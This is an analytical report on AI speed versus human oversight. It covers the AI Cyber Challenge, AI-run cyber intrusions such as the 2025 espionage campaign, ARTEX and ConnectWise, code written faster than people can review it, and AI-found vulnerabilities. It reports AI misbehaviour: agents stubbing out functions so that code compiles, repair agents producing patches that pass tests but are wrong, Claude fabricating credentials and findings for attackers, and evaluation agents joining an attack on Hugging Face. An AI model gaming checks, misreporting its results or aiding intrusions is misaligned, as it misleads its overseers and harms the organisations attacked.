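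Many of these failures had little to do with intelligence. Wireshark's harnesses were so large that some systems ran out of disk space or memory. One flaw caused a crash only the second time the program received the same input, so systems that tried each input only once discarded the right answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a system that did basic fuzzing and basic repair reliably, and nothing else, would have finished in the top three. Similarly, in 2016 a machine that did nothing would have come third.

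Team Atlanta also caught an error in Atlantis a few hours before the final deadline. The rules forbade changes to the harnesses, so Atlantis skipped repairs in any file whose path contained "fuzz". But the organizers' test projects all had names containing "ossfuzz", so Atlantis would have repaired nothing in them. The team fixed the rule, though none of the projects in the final turned out to have such a name. Using eight different repair agents would not have protected against this error if they all followed the same rule.

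The ban on human help made such failures more serious than they would usually be. In ordinary use, somebody would notice in the morning that a system had stopped and restart it. The contest was therefore a strict test of whether the systems could work alone, but its results probably underestimate what the systems could do with a little supervision.

### Patches that pass the tests but are wrong

A patch can stop a crash without fixing the flaw that caused it. Team Atlanta gives the example of a program changed to ignore every error, which no longer crashes but is no safer. The organizers therefore tested each patch with crashing inputs from all seven teams, and people examined the patches after the contest.

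Patch accuracy in the table above varies widely. Across all teams, 99 of 202 patches were accurate. The rules counted redundant patches as inaccurate, so some of the other 103 may have been sound repairs. Theori and All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain submitted many of their inaccurate patches in bursts on one or two challenges. All 11 of Shellphish's patches were accurate, perhaps because it ran a fuzzer on each repaired program for five minutes before submitting.

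Zhang and colleagues measured the problem more directly by giving the planted flaws and their crashing inputs to two repair agents, both running the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code, a general programming agent from Anthropic, produced patches that passed every automatic test for 53 of the 63 flaws, but two reviewers who read the patches found a correct one for only 33. A simple agent that specialized in security produced passing patches for 57 flaws, and the reviewers found a correct one for 31.

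Some wrong patches stopped an endless loop after a fixed number of rounds without removing its cause. A patch to an image library prevented the crash but made the colors wrong along edges. The competing systems did somewhat better than the two agents and correctly repaired 16 flaws that neither agent could. Newer models should do better, but automatic tests that accept such patches can't measure how much better.

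The two agents' use of the model cost $341 in total, but checking whether their repairs were right took one person two weeks of work. That is about 80 hours for 110 results, or 44 minutes each.

### The missing human team

No team of people worked on the same flaws with the same budget and deadlines, so the contest can't show how much faster or cheaper the systems were than people. DARPA compares its $152 with bug bounties, the hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars that companies pay for a report of a flaw. Kathleen Fisher, who headed the office responsible for the contest, says in DARPA's podcast *AIxCC* (2025) that the cost is very low compared with the time a person would need.

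These comparisons are suggestive at best. A bounty hunter searches software that many other people have already checked, and there may be no flaws left to find. In the final, 40 of the 48 scored challenges contained at least one fresh flaw. The size of a bounty also depends partly on how badly a company wants to know about a flaw. The $152 leaves out the cost of developing the systems, and the $2 million grants to the finalists alone come to $14 million. If people used the systems widely, copying would spread the development cost over many more repairs.

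The most informative comparison would have been with tool-augmented humans, for instance a second Team Atlanta that could restart Atlantis and reject its bad patches. Human approval might even have been practical, since one person checking Atlantis's 37 patches at 44 minutes each would have needed 27 hours, spread over six days. In a six-hour challenge, a patch would have lost 8% of its maximum value for each hour it waited, and patches that arrived together or at night would have waited longer. The speed argument is therefore right here too that waiting for approval loses value, but at the volume of this contest a reviewer would have lost the team only a modest number of points.

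### From the contest to real software

The 45 minutes also exclude the time needed to get a repair into use. The systems worked on copies, so no maintainer had to read and accept their patches.

After the contest, all seven teams published their code, which anyone could copy for free. But *OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half a year later the systems were still largely unusable outside the teams that had built them. They depended on the contest's cloud computing setup, which the organizers had shut down, and Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines. Some teams had released versions that ran on one computer, including a laptop version from Trail of Bits.

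Chin and colleagues, several of whom had worked on Atlantis, built a common platform on which the systems can run locally and exchange findings. After they moved Atlantis to the platform, Atlantis found ten previously unknown flaws in eight projects, three of them serious. In April 2026 the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, took over hosting the platform (Diecks, 2026, *From AIxCC to OpenSSF*). DARPA and ARPA-H had set aside $1.4 million to reward teams for getting their systems used in critical software.

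Woeste gives the most complete figures for what followed. All You Need IS A Fuzzing Brain found 62 flaws in 26 projects, of which maintainers had confirmed 43 and repaired 36. 42-b3yond-6ug found 12 flaws in the Linux kernel and related software, and ten in other programs. Team Atlanta used the new platform to find 25 flaws in 16 projects. Nine of these had been repaired, and maintainers had confirmed another eight and were still working on them. Some of the rest may have been found too recently for maintainers to have dealt with them, but even these fairly small numbers left a backlog, well before better models produced much larger ones.

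## Cyber intrusions run by AI agents

Since 2025, spies and criminals have used AI agents to break into the networks of real organizations. Unlike the systems in the AI Cyber Challenge, which worked unopposed on copies of software, these agents face network owners who try to stop them. An intruder can succeed by finishing before anyone responds, so speed could matter here even if the agents are no more skilled than people.

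### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic found that hackers were using its programming agent, Claude Code, to spy on organizations. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group broke into a handful of them.

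People chose the targets, and Anthropic estimates that the AI then did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The operators made decisions at only a few points in each intrusion, such as when to start the actual attack, whether to use stolen passwords and which data to take. Anthropic gives typical times for two parts of the work:

| Task | Claude's work | Operator's part |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a way into a network and using it | 1–4 hours | 2–10 minutes |
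| Copying a database and sorting its contents | 2–6 hours | 5–20 minutes |

At the upper end of both ranges, the operator spends 30 minutes on ten hours of Claude's work. By Amdahl's law, removing the operator would make the intrusion only 5% faster. One operator could also supervise about 20 such intrusions at once. These figures leave out any delay between Claude finishing its work and the operator getting to it, which could be a whole night.

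Approving each action would have been far slower. Anthropic reports peak rates of several operations per second. At two per second, the AI would perform 7,200 operations in an hour, and a person who spent a minute approving each one would need 120 hours. The hackers avoided this delay by approving phases instead of actions, so they kept control in much the way Narayanan and Kapoor recommend for legitimate users.

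No person could match those request rates, but they combine the requests of several copies of Claude working on several targets at once. They don't show that any single agent was especially fast. The hours in the table suggest ordinary working speeds, so the clearer advantage was the number of copies.

Claude also made things up. It reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. A program can test a password in a second, but judging whether a document is secret and valuable usually takes someone who knows the subject. Anthropic considers these fabrications an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

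Some security researchers doubted the report. Dan Tentler, the founder of a security firm, told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic had published no technical traces that outsiders could use to check its account.

The figure of 80 to 90% is also hard to interpret. Anthropic based it on request volumes and patterns of activity, but hackers have long used ordinary programs to carry out most of the operations in an attack. A scanner that tests 10,000 addresses does nearly all the work by that measure, though it involves no decisions. The hours of unsupervised work between approvals are better evidence of autonomy, but the report of them also comes from Anthropic, which recommends its models for defense.

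### A simulated attack in 32 steps

Tests on simulated networks are easier to interpret. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called "The Last Ones". According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the attacker has to complete a 32-step chain that ends with copying sensitive data from a protected database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours.

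In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version finished in 6 of 10 attempts. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10.

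A small improvement at each step could explain the increase from three to six. If all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attempt, a model needs a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six. With only ten attempts, part of the difference could also be luck.

The results are better evidence of skill than of speed. AISI gives a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt but no running times. We can't convert those tokens to hours, because an agent reads far more tokens than it writes, and reads them much faster.

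Parallel attempts would help an attacker who had unlimited tries. A model that finishes 30% of the time has an 83% chance of finishing at least once in five attempts. But AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. In a real network, the first failed attempt might alert defenders and make the next four harder. The model also started with access to the network, which a real intruder would first have to gain.

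*AgentCyberRange* (2026), an independent set of simulated networks, likewise found that agents could complete a substantial share of realistic attack tasks but were far from reliable. Their results varied widely between runs, and they left warning signs on defended networks.

### Attacks with fewer people

By the spring of 2026, criminals were using agents for larger parts of their operations. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes a case investigated by Google's security company Mandiant. In under six hours, an attacker used a coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and digital keys. That is quick, though Google doesn't say how long a skilled person would have needed.

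Google said in September that it had not yet seen anyone use a fully autonomous attack system against real targets, but two months later it reported a case. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes the system, which monitored popular software for new patches, worked out which flaws the patches fixed, and attacked websites that might still have those flaws. The targets appear to have been French media, entertainment and education websites.

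Otto says that no human was in the loop at any stage, but the words he quotes from Google cover only finding and exploiting flaws. Google's evidence came from a server the attackers had left exposed, which contained stolen data but couldn't show everything the operator had done. Somebody also had to build the system and give it a purpose, so people were still directing the operation even though they no longer approved individual attacks.

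The security company Symantec found another agent whose instructions allowed up to 100,000 actions without approval, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*. That is how many actions the agent was allowed, not how many it took, and Symantec caught it on a decoy that didn't run the agent's tools. The agent's methods weren't new, but it could let less skilled people use them.

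In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's investigation. They are the largest known group of agents to take part in such an attack, and they weren't working for criminals.

Attackers who can attack many targets at once can also accept a low success rate. ARTEX, a free program that runs AI agents to test a network's security, became popular with attackers soon after its release in July 2026. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* cites the security company CrowdStrike, which says one espionage group used it against more than 200 organizations and broke into at least nine. If nine is close to the true number, about 95% of the targets escaped. A team that spent a week on each target would need nearly four years to attack 200, but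 a team that can attack them all at once may consider nine break-ins enough.

Small groups gain the most from using AI agents for cyber intrusions. South Korean police arrested seven people over attacks on more than 90 organizations. The group stole about 8.2 million records in these attacks, most of which it carried out with ARTEX.

### What speed gained in the ConnectWise attack

ConnectWise sells software that other companies use to manage their computers. In October 2026 it discovered that intruders were using its access to reach its customers. Microsoft attributed the attack to a China-aligned group that had used ARTEX against hundreds of organizations since September. China regularly denies such accusations.

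The group ran two very fast operations, with opposite results. Tom's Hardware's *China-aligned hackers deploy AI agents in massive ConnectWise supply chain attack* reports that the group's agents tried to guess passwords for 327 accounts at eight organizations, at up to 2,900 guesses a minute. All of the more than 151,000 guesses failed, and automatic account locks blocked almost 98% of them. If a lock allows only ten wrong guesses an hour, a program that can make thousands a minute has no advantage over a person guessing by hand.

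But the group had also stolen credentials that ConnectWise's own programs used to log in to customers' systems. With four of them, the agents logged in more than 200 times in under four minutes. At that rate, they could try all roughly 2,250 customer systems on their list in about 45 minutes. A person who needed a minute for each would take most of a working week, long enough for somebody to notice and revoke the credentials.

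Speed therefore mattered a great deal once the attackers had the right keys, but hardly at all before that. It isn't clear that using the keys required AI. The security company Huntress saw the sign-ins go through customers in sorted order, a few seconds apart, which suggested a simple script working through a list. Nobody has said publicly how the group stole the keys, so we can't tell whether the agents' skill helped with the theft.

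Accounts of the damage also differ. In News' *FBI warns hackers using AI-powered tool to automate cyberattacks worldwide* (2026), the FBI says only that the attackers tried to sign in to more than 2,250 customer systems. Some reports described all these attempts as successful. Huntress, which sells security services, counted 162 systems with unauthorized sign-ins by October 16 and more than 300 a day later. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese-linked hackers compromise ConnectWise, target hundreds in global attack*, Microsoft said most attempts in the wider campaign failed, but the group quickly gained lasting high-level access at many organizations.

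### Attack times and response times

Public figures on timing come from a few well-known cases, and some are from companies that sell cybersecurity. The first two rows below are from the security company GreyNoise, as reported in TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack*. The third is from the FBI, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX*. The ConnectWise dates are from Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft: Chinese State Actor Used AI to Compromise ConnectWise Tenants*.

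| Interval | Time | Case |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of a flaw to mass attack | 4 days | PaperCut print servers, August 2026 (vendor figure) |
| First entry to control of the network | Minutes | The same attack (vendor figure) |
| First targeting to high-level access | Under 3 hours | Some ARTEX intrusions |
| First suspicious activity to discovery of the misused access | 2 days | ConnectWise |
| Discovery to the start of restoring service | About 5 days | ConnectWise |
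| Detection to mapping the full campaign | 10 days | Anthropic, 2025 |

The attack times come from fast cases, so the table doesn't show how far ahead attackers usually are. Defenders can also act before they fully understand an attack. Anthropic banned accounts as it found them, and ConnectWise took services offline while still investigating. Even so, a three-hour attack could run 16 times in the two days before ConnectWise found the misused access.

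Owners had four days to protect themselves before the PaperCut attack, and six months before the SQL Slammer worm of 2003. These two cases don't establish a trend, because attackers sometimes needed only days even before they had AI. But owners who take months to install security fixes are relying on attackers to take longer than that.

Attackers would gain less from even faster attacks than the increase in speed suggests. Suppose a patch comes out on the day a flaw is disclosed, and an owner installs it 14 days later. If attacks begin on the fourth day, the owner is exposed for ten days. If AI brings the first attack forward to the first hour, the owner is exposed for about 14 days, or 40% longer. An owner who installs patches within three days avoids the slower attack but is still exposed to the faster one.

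Patching software quickly doesn't help against zero-days, which are flaws that attackers exploit before the software's maker knows about them. Google counted 22 of these in August 2026, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. August could be an unusual month, and the count also depends on how hard people look.

AI can also slow defenders down without breaking into anything, by producing many faulty attacks that they have to check to find the ones that work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language for websites, fixed two flaws on October 21, hundreds of programs that supposedly exploited them appeared online. Most didn't work, and Google thinks AI probably wrote them. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) says the security community had to check each one. If there were 300 and each check took half an hour, the checking would take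 150 hours.

### Whether defenders can automate as fast

Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* says that defending at human speed against machine-speed threats "isn't feasible", and recommends Google's automated products. This seems right about responding to an attack that takes minutes, but less so about prevention. John Hultquist, Google's chief threat analyst, says in Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help* that attackers mostly still go after known problems that nobody has fixed. People can fix many of those at human speed, before an attack begins.

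Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues tested automated response directly. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, set AI attackers against AI defenders on simulated networks. Several of them work for Alias Robotics, a security company whose own small model, alias2-mini, took part. The attacker, running Claude Opus 4.6, had an hour to collect "flags", files that proved it had broken into a computer:

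| Network | No defender | One defender on one computer | One defender with access to every computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 flags | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 flags | 18–21 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

On the smaller network, with no defender, the attacker took 29 minutes to collect its first flag. A defender with access to every computer secured all six within three minutes, so automated defense can be fast enough. The defender knew the network in advance, whereas the attacker had to explore it, as often happens in reality.

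But the perfect scores are less impressive than they look, because on the larger network the defenders won by blocking connections so broadly that nobody could reach any server. The experiment didn't deduct points for cutting off legitimate users, so it can't show whether the defense was worth the disruption.

In a more realistic simulation of a company, the slower of two AI defenders did better because it made better decisions. Both had a 30-minute head start. The small model noticed the attacker ten times sooner than Opus did, but it failed to change stolen passwords and locked itself out of the system. The attacker took control of 11 of the 13 computers, as many as with no defender. With Opus defending, the attacker took control of 45% fewer.

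The same research gives some evidence that a better model helps attackers more than a larger team of agents does. On a network of 15 computers, a single agent running Opus 4.6 found 14 of 27 flags in about eight hours. A team of agents running the same model found 19, but it had looked up published solutions, and the researchers could verify only 14. The older Opus 4.5 never found more than eight.

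How much a defender can safely automate depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Locking an account after ten wrong passwords affects only that account, and the help desk can easily undo it, even if the lock wrongly catches five employees a day. Disconnecting a hospital's servers could endanger patients, so somebody may want to confirm the alarm first, which gives a fast attacker more time. Attackers don't need the same caution, because they lose little if their agent breaks something in a stranger's network.

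For now, fast attacks are also fairly easy to spot. Google says current systems sacrifice stealth for speed, and the FBI recommends watching for bursts of automated requests. An agent that makes thousands of requests a minute is easy to distinguish from an employee. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns*, Google expects more sophisticated autonomous attacks within three to six months of its November report, and better stealth in time. If attackers have to slow down to avoid notice, they lose their speed advantage, but they can still attack hundreds of organizations at once.

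Defenders can't count on someone else to stop the agents. In 2025, the hackers depended on a model that ran on Anthropic's service, so Anthropic could ban their accounts. ARTEX works with many models, including open ones that attackers can run on their own or stolen computers. The FBI found that attackers mostly used low-cost Chinese models from DeepSeek. The developer removed ARTEX from its public website in October, but copies remain available.

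Defenders do control their own networks. In at least one customer's system, a ConnectWise program had enough access to give itself the highest administrator rights. Months before the attack, the owner could have limited that program to the access it needed for backups. That could have prevented this step however fast the attackers were.

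## Software written faster than people can review it

Software companies usually have a second programmer read each change to a program before accepting it, and they keep records of who read what. Programming is therefore a good test of the premise that work can go no faster than the person who must approve each step. If AI agents write most of the changes, either the work slows to the reviewers' speed or the company finds a way to accept changes without waiting for them.

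### A million new lines in eleven days

In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to port Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, from the programming language Zig to Rust. He wanted it in Rust because Rust prevents many of the memory errors that kept crashing the Zig version. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026) describes how the agents translated 535,496 lines of code in 11 days, for about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed a year, which would make the port about 33 times faster.

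He set up about 50 workflows, loops in which agents take a task from a list, do it and check it. At the peak, four workflows ran at once, each with 16 copies of a Claude model. The copies wrote 690 million tokens. Writing nonstop at a standard 54 tokens a second each, 64 copies would have produced that much in just over two days. Most of the 11 days therefore probably went on reading, testing and waiting. One slow search froze the computer's disk for minutes.

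The agents didn't have to decide what Bun should do, because they could copy the old version's behavior. Sumner had them translate it as literally as possible and leave improvements for later. Bun's tests were in a third language, TypeScript, so they could run on either version, and on one Linux system they made nearly 1.4 million checks. Few programming projects start with both a working program that settles almost every design question and automated tests that can check the new version against it.

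Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig code into Rust, and tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. One copy of Claude then translated each file, and two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The compiler, which turns code into a program the computer can run, reported about 16,000 errors, which the agents divided among themselves. They then worked through the failing tests until the whole set passed on May 14.

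When Sumner asked for code that would compile, some copies replaced the troublesome functions with empty placeholders that compiled but did nothing. He noticed and told the reviewing copies to reject such workarounds.

Sumner couldn't have approved every change himself. In the busiest hour the agents saved 695 changes, which would have taken him more than 11 hours to approve at a minute each. The finished port added just over a million lines. At 500 lines an hour, one person would need about a working year to read them. Sumner thinks three engineers would have taken that long to write them. Instead of approving every change, he read a lot of the code beside the original, checked that the reviewing agents caught real differences, and corrected their instructions when something went wrong.

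By July 8 his team had found and fixed 19 faults that the port introduced. One came from a line that looked almost the same in both languages. In Zig, a certain kind of check runs in every version of a program, but the Rust compiler leaves its counterpart out of the version that users receive. The original code had a necessary step inside the check, so the users' version lacked that step. The tests and the reviewing agents had missed the fault.

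Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, found in July that Anthropic's Claude Code was already running the Rust version on what he took to be millions of devices, while Bun still offered it only as a preview. The count of 19 is therefore a minimum, and it comes from an employee of the company that sells the model. Sumner also says the new version fixes 128 bugs in the old one.

As a tool-augmented human, Sumner made the large decisions, such as whether to port Bun, how literally to translate it and when to accept the result. The agents' speed was therefore also his. But to get that speed he gave up approving individual changes, which was possible because Bun's tests did much of the checking.

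### A company that doubled its output

Most programmers add new features, for which nobody has written such a complete set of tests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to double their number of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program that colleagues can review before somebody merges it into the main version.

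The average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level raised output by 46%. Two stricter methods gave average gains of 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with practice.

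The developers' pull requests also got larger, so they weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces. But He and colleagues treat the results as an upper bound on what other companies can expect, because this one put no limit on what it paid for AI tools and had many new projects, where AI helped most. In code from before 2022, the gain was about 12% and could have been due to chance.

In total, the company's developers opened 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewed them. Applying the study's percentages to every 100 earlier pull requests gives roughly this picture:

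| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| A person approved it without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |
| Total | 100 | 310 |

People reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. AI reviewers covered some of these, and the share of pull requests they examined rose from about 19% to 84%.

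Human reviewers did limit how quickly the changes they commented on were merged. Before the increase, one in ten of these changes took more than about 63 hours from the first saved work to merging. That figure peaked at 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026. The company's overall times improved only because reviewers commented on fewer changes.

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that human approval would turn into rubber-stamping, or that companies that kept it would lose to a competitor that skipped it. Here an internal target had much the same effect, without any competitor. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, but the typical reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

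The study found no sudden drop in quality, though the share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%. Reverts, which undo an earlier change, became a slightly smaller share of the total. Developers were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features.

These measures are reassuring about obvious mistakes but are weaker evidence about hidden ones, because people revert a change only after they notice a problem, and they may notice fewer problems when they read less code. The Heartbleed bug, for example, went unnoticed for years.

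Public projects also show less human review of AI-written code, though the pattern is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined 2,135 code repositories from 224 organizations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, and typically about eight percentage points fewer of those that did. This gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very productive people caused it. The review rate for contributors the study calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, so AI can't explain all of the difference. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI in open-source projects closed without any explicit review.

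### From more code to more software

A company can merge a change that nobody ever uses. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) therefore looks at several stages of production. It combines records of AI use with the activity of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Tools that complete lines of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40%. The cumulative gain reached 140% with agents that work alongside a programmer and 180% with agents that work by themselves.

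Most of this gain disappeared before the software reached users. According to MIT Sloan, the developers who used AI started 50% more projects and made 30% more releases. More new apps appeared in the app stores, but downloads and user reviews didn't rise to match.

Amdahl's law gives a rough estimate of how much of the work AI didn't speed up. If developers code 2.8 times as fast and release 1.3 times as much, coding was originally about 36% of the job. That is close to Narayanan's guess that a third of intellectual work consists of actually doing the task. On this calculation, infinitely fast coding would lead to 1.56 times as many releases.

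Demirer and colleagues estimate that human effort is even harder to replace. They measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which shows how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another. It is zero for left and right shoes, because extra left shoes are useless. Amdahl's law is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.5, and their estimate for AI and human effort is 0.25. In the standard formula, making the coding s times faster then multiplies output by

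S = 1 / ((1 − w) + w/s<sup>3</sup>)<sup>1/3</sup>,

where w is the weight of coding in the whole job. A weight of 0.57 gives the observed 1.3 when s is 2.8. Even infinitely fast coding would raise it only to about 1.32. This is just an illustration, because twice as many commits may not mean twice as much useful code.

Waiting for review can explain part of the gap between commits and releases. But the company in He and colleagues' study let many changes skip review, and other developers could do the same. They would still have to decide what to build, find out whether it works for users and take responsibility for it. Review can't explain the flat downloads, because those apps were already on sale. People have limited time for new apps, and many of the extra ones may not have been worth downloading.

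### Flaws found faster than people can fix them

Someone who finds a flaw in another person's software can't skip the reviewer, as the company's managers can. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, in which it and about 50 partners used its model Claude Mythos Preview to look for security flaws. Anthropic also ran the model on more than 1,000 open-source projects. The maintainers of such projects are often volunteers, and they have to understand each report, then write and publish a fix.

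Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count for open-source software, which includes flaws that other Claude models found. These were the figures on November 2, 2026:

| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| The models suspected a flaw | 37,966 |
| Outside security firms reviewed it | 6,376 |
| The firms confirmed it as real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers received a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers acknowledged the report | 3,635 |
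| Maintainers released a repair | 629 |

The firms confirmed 94% of the suspected flaws they reviewed, so false alarms weren't the main problem. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without this outside check, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings.

Maintainers had repaired about 12% of the reported flaws. If nearly all the repairs came after April, they made about 90 a month, and at that rate the remaining reports would take about four years. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from May, offered three explanations for the low number: many reports were still recent, some repairs were unannounced, and maintainers already had too much to do.

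The first explanation has since become weaker. By May 22, Anthropic had sent 1,129 unchecked reports. Even if all 629 repairs were for these, 500 had led to no known repair more than five months later. Some were probably false alarms or too minor to fix, but it's unlikely that most were. According to the May update, serious flaws took two weeks on average to repair, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

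Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the small number of repairs "weird" and criticized Anthropic for withholding details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Anthropic has since published more about individual flaws, but outsiders still can't check most of the 37,966.

Maintainers' own accounts clearly show that they have a heavy load of reports to review, from many people and many models. Daniel Stenberg leads curl, a data-transfer program that runs on a huge number of devices. He wrote in his newsletter *Daniel's week* (April 2026) that worthless AI-written reports had given way to "a massive load of good reports", about one every 20 hours. His *curl up 2026 summary* mentions that Mythos had found only one flaw in curl.

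Stenberg's *curl summer of bliss* (2026) then announced that the project would accept no reports of security flaws in July, to give its maintainers a vacation. At the April rate, about 40 reports would have come in before submissions reopened on August 3. Attackers could keep looking for flaws during the pause. In October, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026), the project brought forward a release that fixed 22 flaws because one was serious.

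The maintainers of Linux, the operating system on most web servers, had a similar experience. In *Significant raise of reports*, Willy Tarreau (wtarreau, 2026) said that reports to the Linux security list had risen from two or three a week to between five and ten a day in about two years. Most of the new reports were correct, and the team had to bring in more maintainers.

Many of the reports were also duplicates. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* quotes the creator of Linux saying in May that AI reports had made the list "almost entirely unmanageable", because different people found the same flaws with the same tools. Each duplicate takes up a maintainer's time. Attackers can use similar tools, too. Torvalds concluded that flaws found by AI aren't really secret, and Tom's Hardware reports that Linux developers now want people to report such flaws publicly to the relevant maintainers.

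Repairs can speed up when enough people work on them. TechSpot (2026) reports that Linux developers now fix nearly 2,000 recorded security flaws per release, up from about 500 for several years before. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos. Anthropic's business customers used another Claude model to repair more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, over three times as many as open-source maintainers had repaired by November. Anthropic says this was mainly because the businesses were fixing their own code and didn't have to wait for volunteers.

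### What can replace a human reviewer

AI reviewers are the obvious replacement for human reviewers, because a company can add them as quickly as it adds AI writers. During the Bun port, they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have released the same piece of memory twice. Their main disadvantage is that they can make the same mistakes as one another, so a second AI reviewer may add less than a check that fails in different ways, such as a good set of tests.

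Tests can run on every change, but they cover only what somebody thought to test, so wrong repairs can pass them, as happened in the AI Cyber Challenge. Fuzzers can generate extra tests. Bun's team now runs them on the parts of Bun that read code and data files, and 100 billion runs have led to about 15 repairs. People still review those repairs, which is easy with so few.

A formal proof can cover every possible input. Rust's compiler does something similar on a small scale by rejecting most code that could misuse memory. However, about 4% of Bun's Rust code is in sections marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for some of these checks. The compiler also can't check whether the program does what its users want. For example, one of the 19 faults in the port printed a stray letter after the names of software packages, which didn't involve any misuse of memory. To prove that a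 program does what it should, somebody first has to write an exact description of what that is, and most software has no such description.

Sampling keeps people involved but won't catch every mistake. Suppose agents make 300 changes a day, three of which contain a serious fault, and a reviewer reads 30 chosen at random. On average she finds one fault every three or four days and misses 90% of them. She can still estimate how often the agents fail and warn others if they get worse. She would catch more by reading the riskiest changes, such as those that affect passwords or payments, if she could identify them in advance. Similarly, He and colleagues advise companies to decide beforehand which changes can go through without human review.

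A company can also accept changes that nobody has read and undo them if something goes wrong. Suppose it has 10 million daily users and gives a new version to 1% of them. If each uses the program once a day and a fault crashes one session in 10,000, about ten crashes will show up on the first day, before everyone else gets the new version. This approach uses the first users as testers, and it only works for harm that somebody notices quickly and can reverse. If the fault let someone steal passwords, going back to the previous version wouldn't make them secret again.

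## AI research done by thousands of agents at once

AI companies now use their own models to do AI research, and people who expect AI to gain a decisive advantage rely on this case more than any other. If a company's agents speed up its AI research, it gets better agents, which can do the next round of research faster still. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, predicts that the effective workforce of each leading laboratory will grow from several thousand to hundreds of thousands within a few years, most of them AI systems.

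### Three imaginary companies

In *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, Greenblatt and Lifland (2025) estimate how much such a workforce would help by comparing three imaginary companies. Each has the same total amount of computing, equal to 10 million Nvidia H100 chips running for a year.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time for research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
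| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Their ability | Median at a leading AI company | Mixed, including some of the best | Equal to the world's 100 best |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

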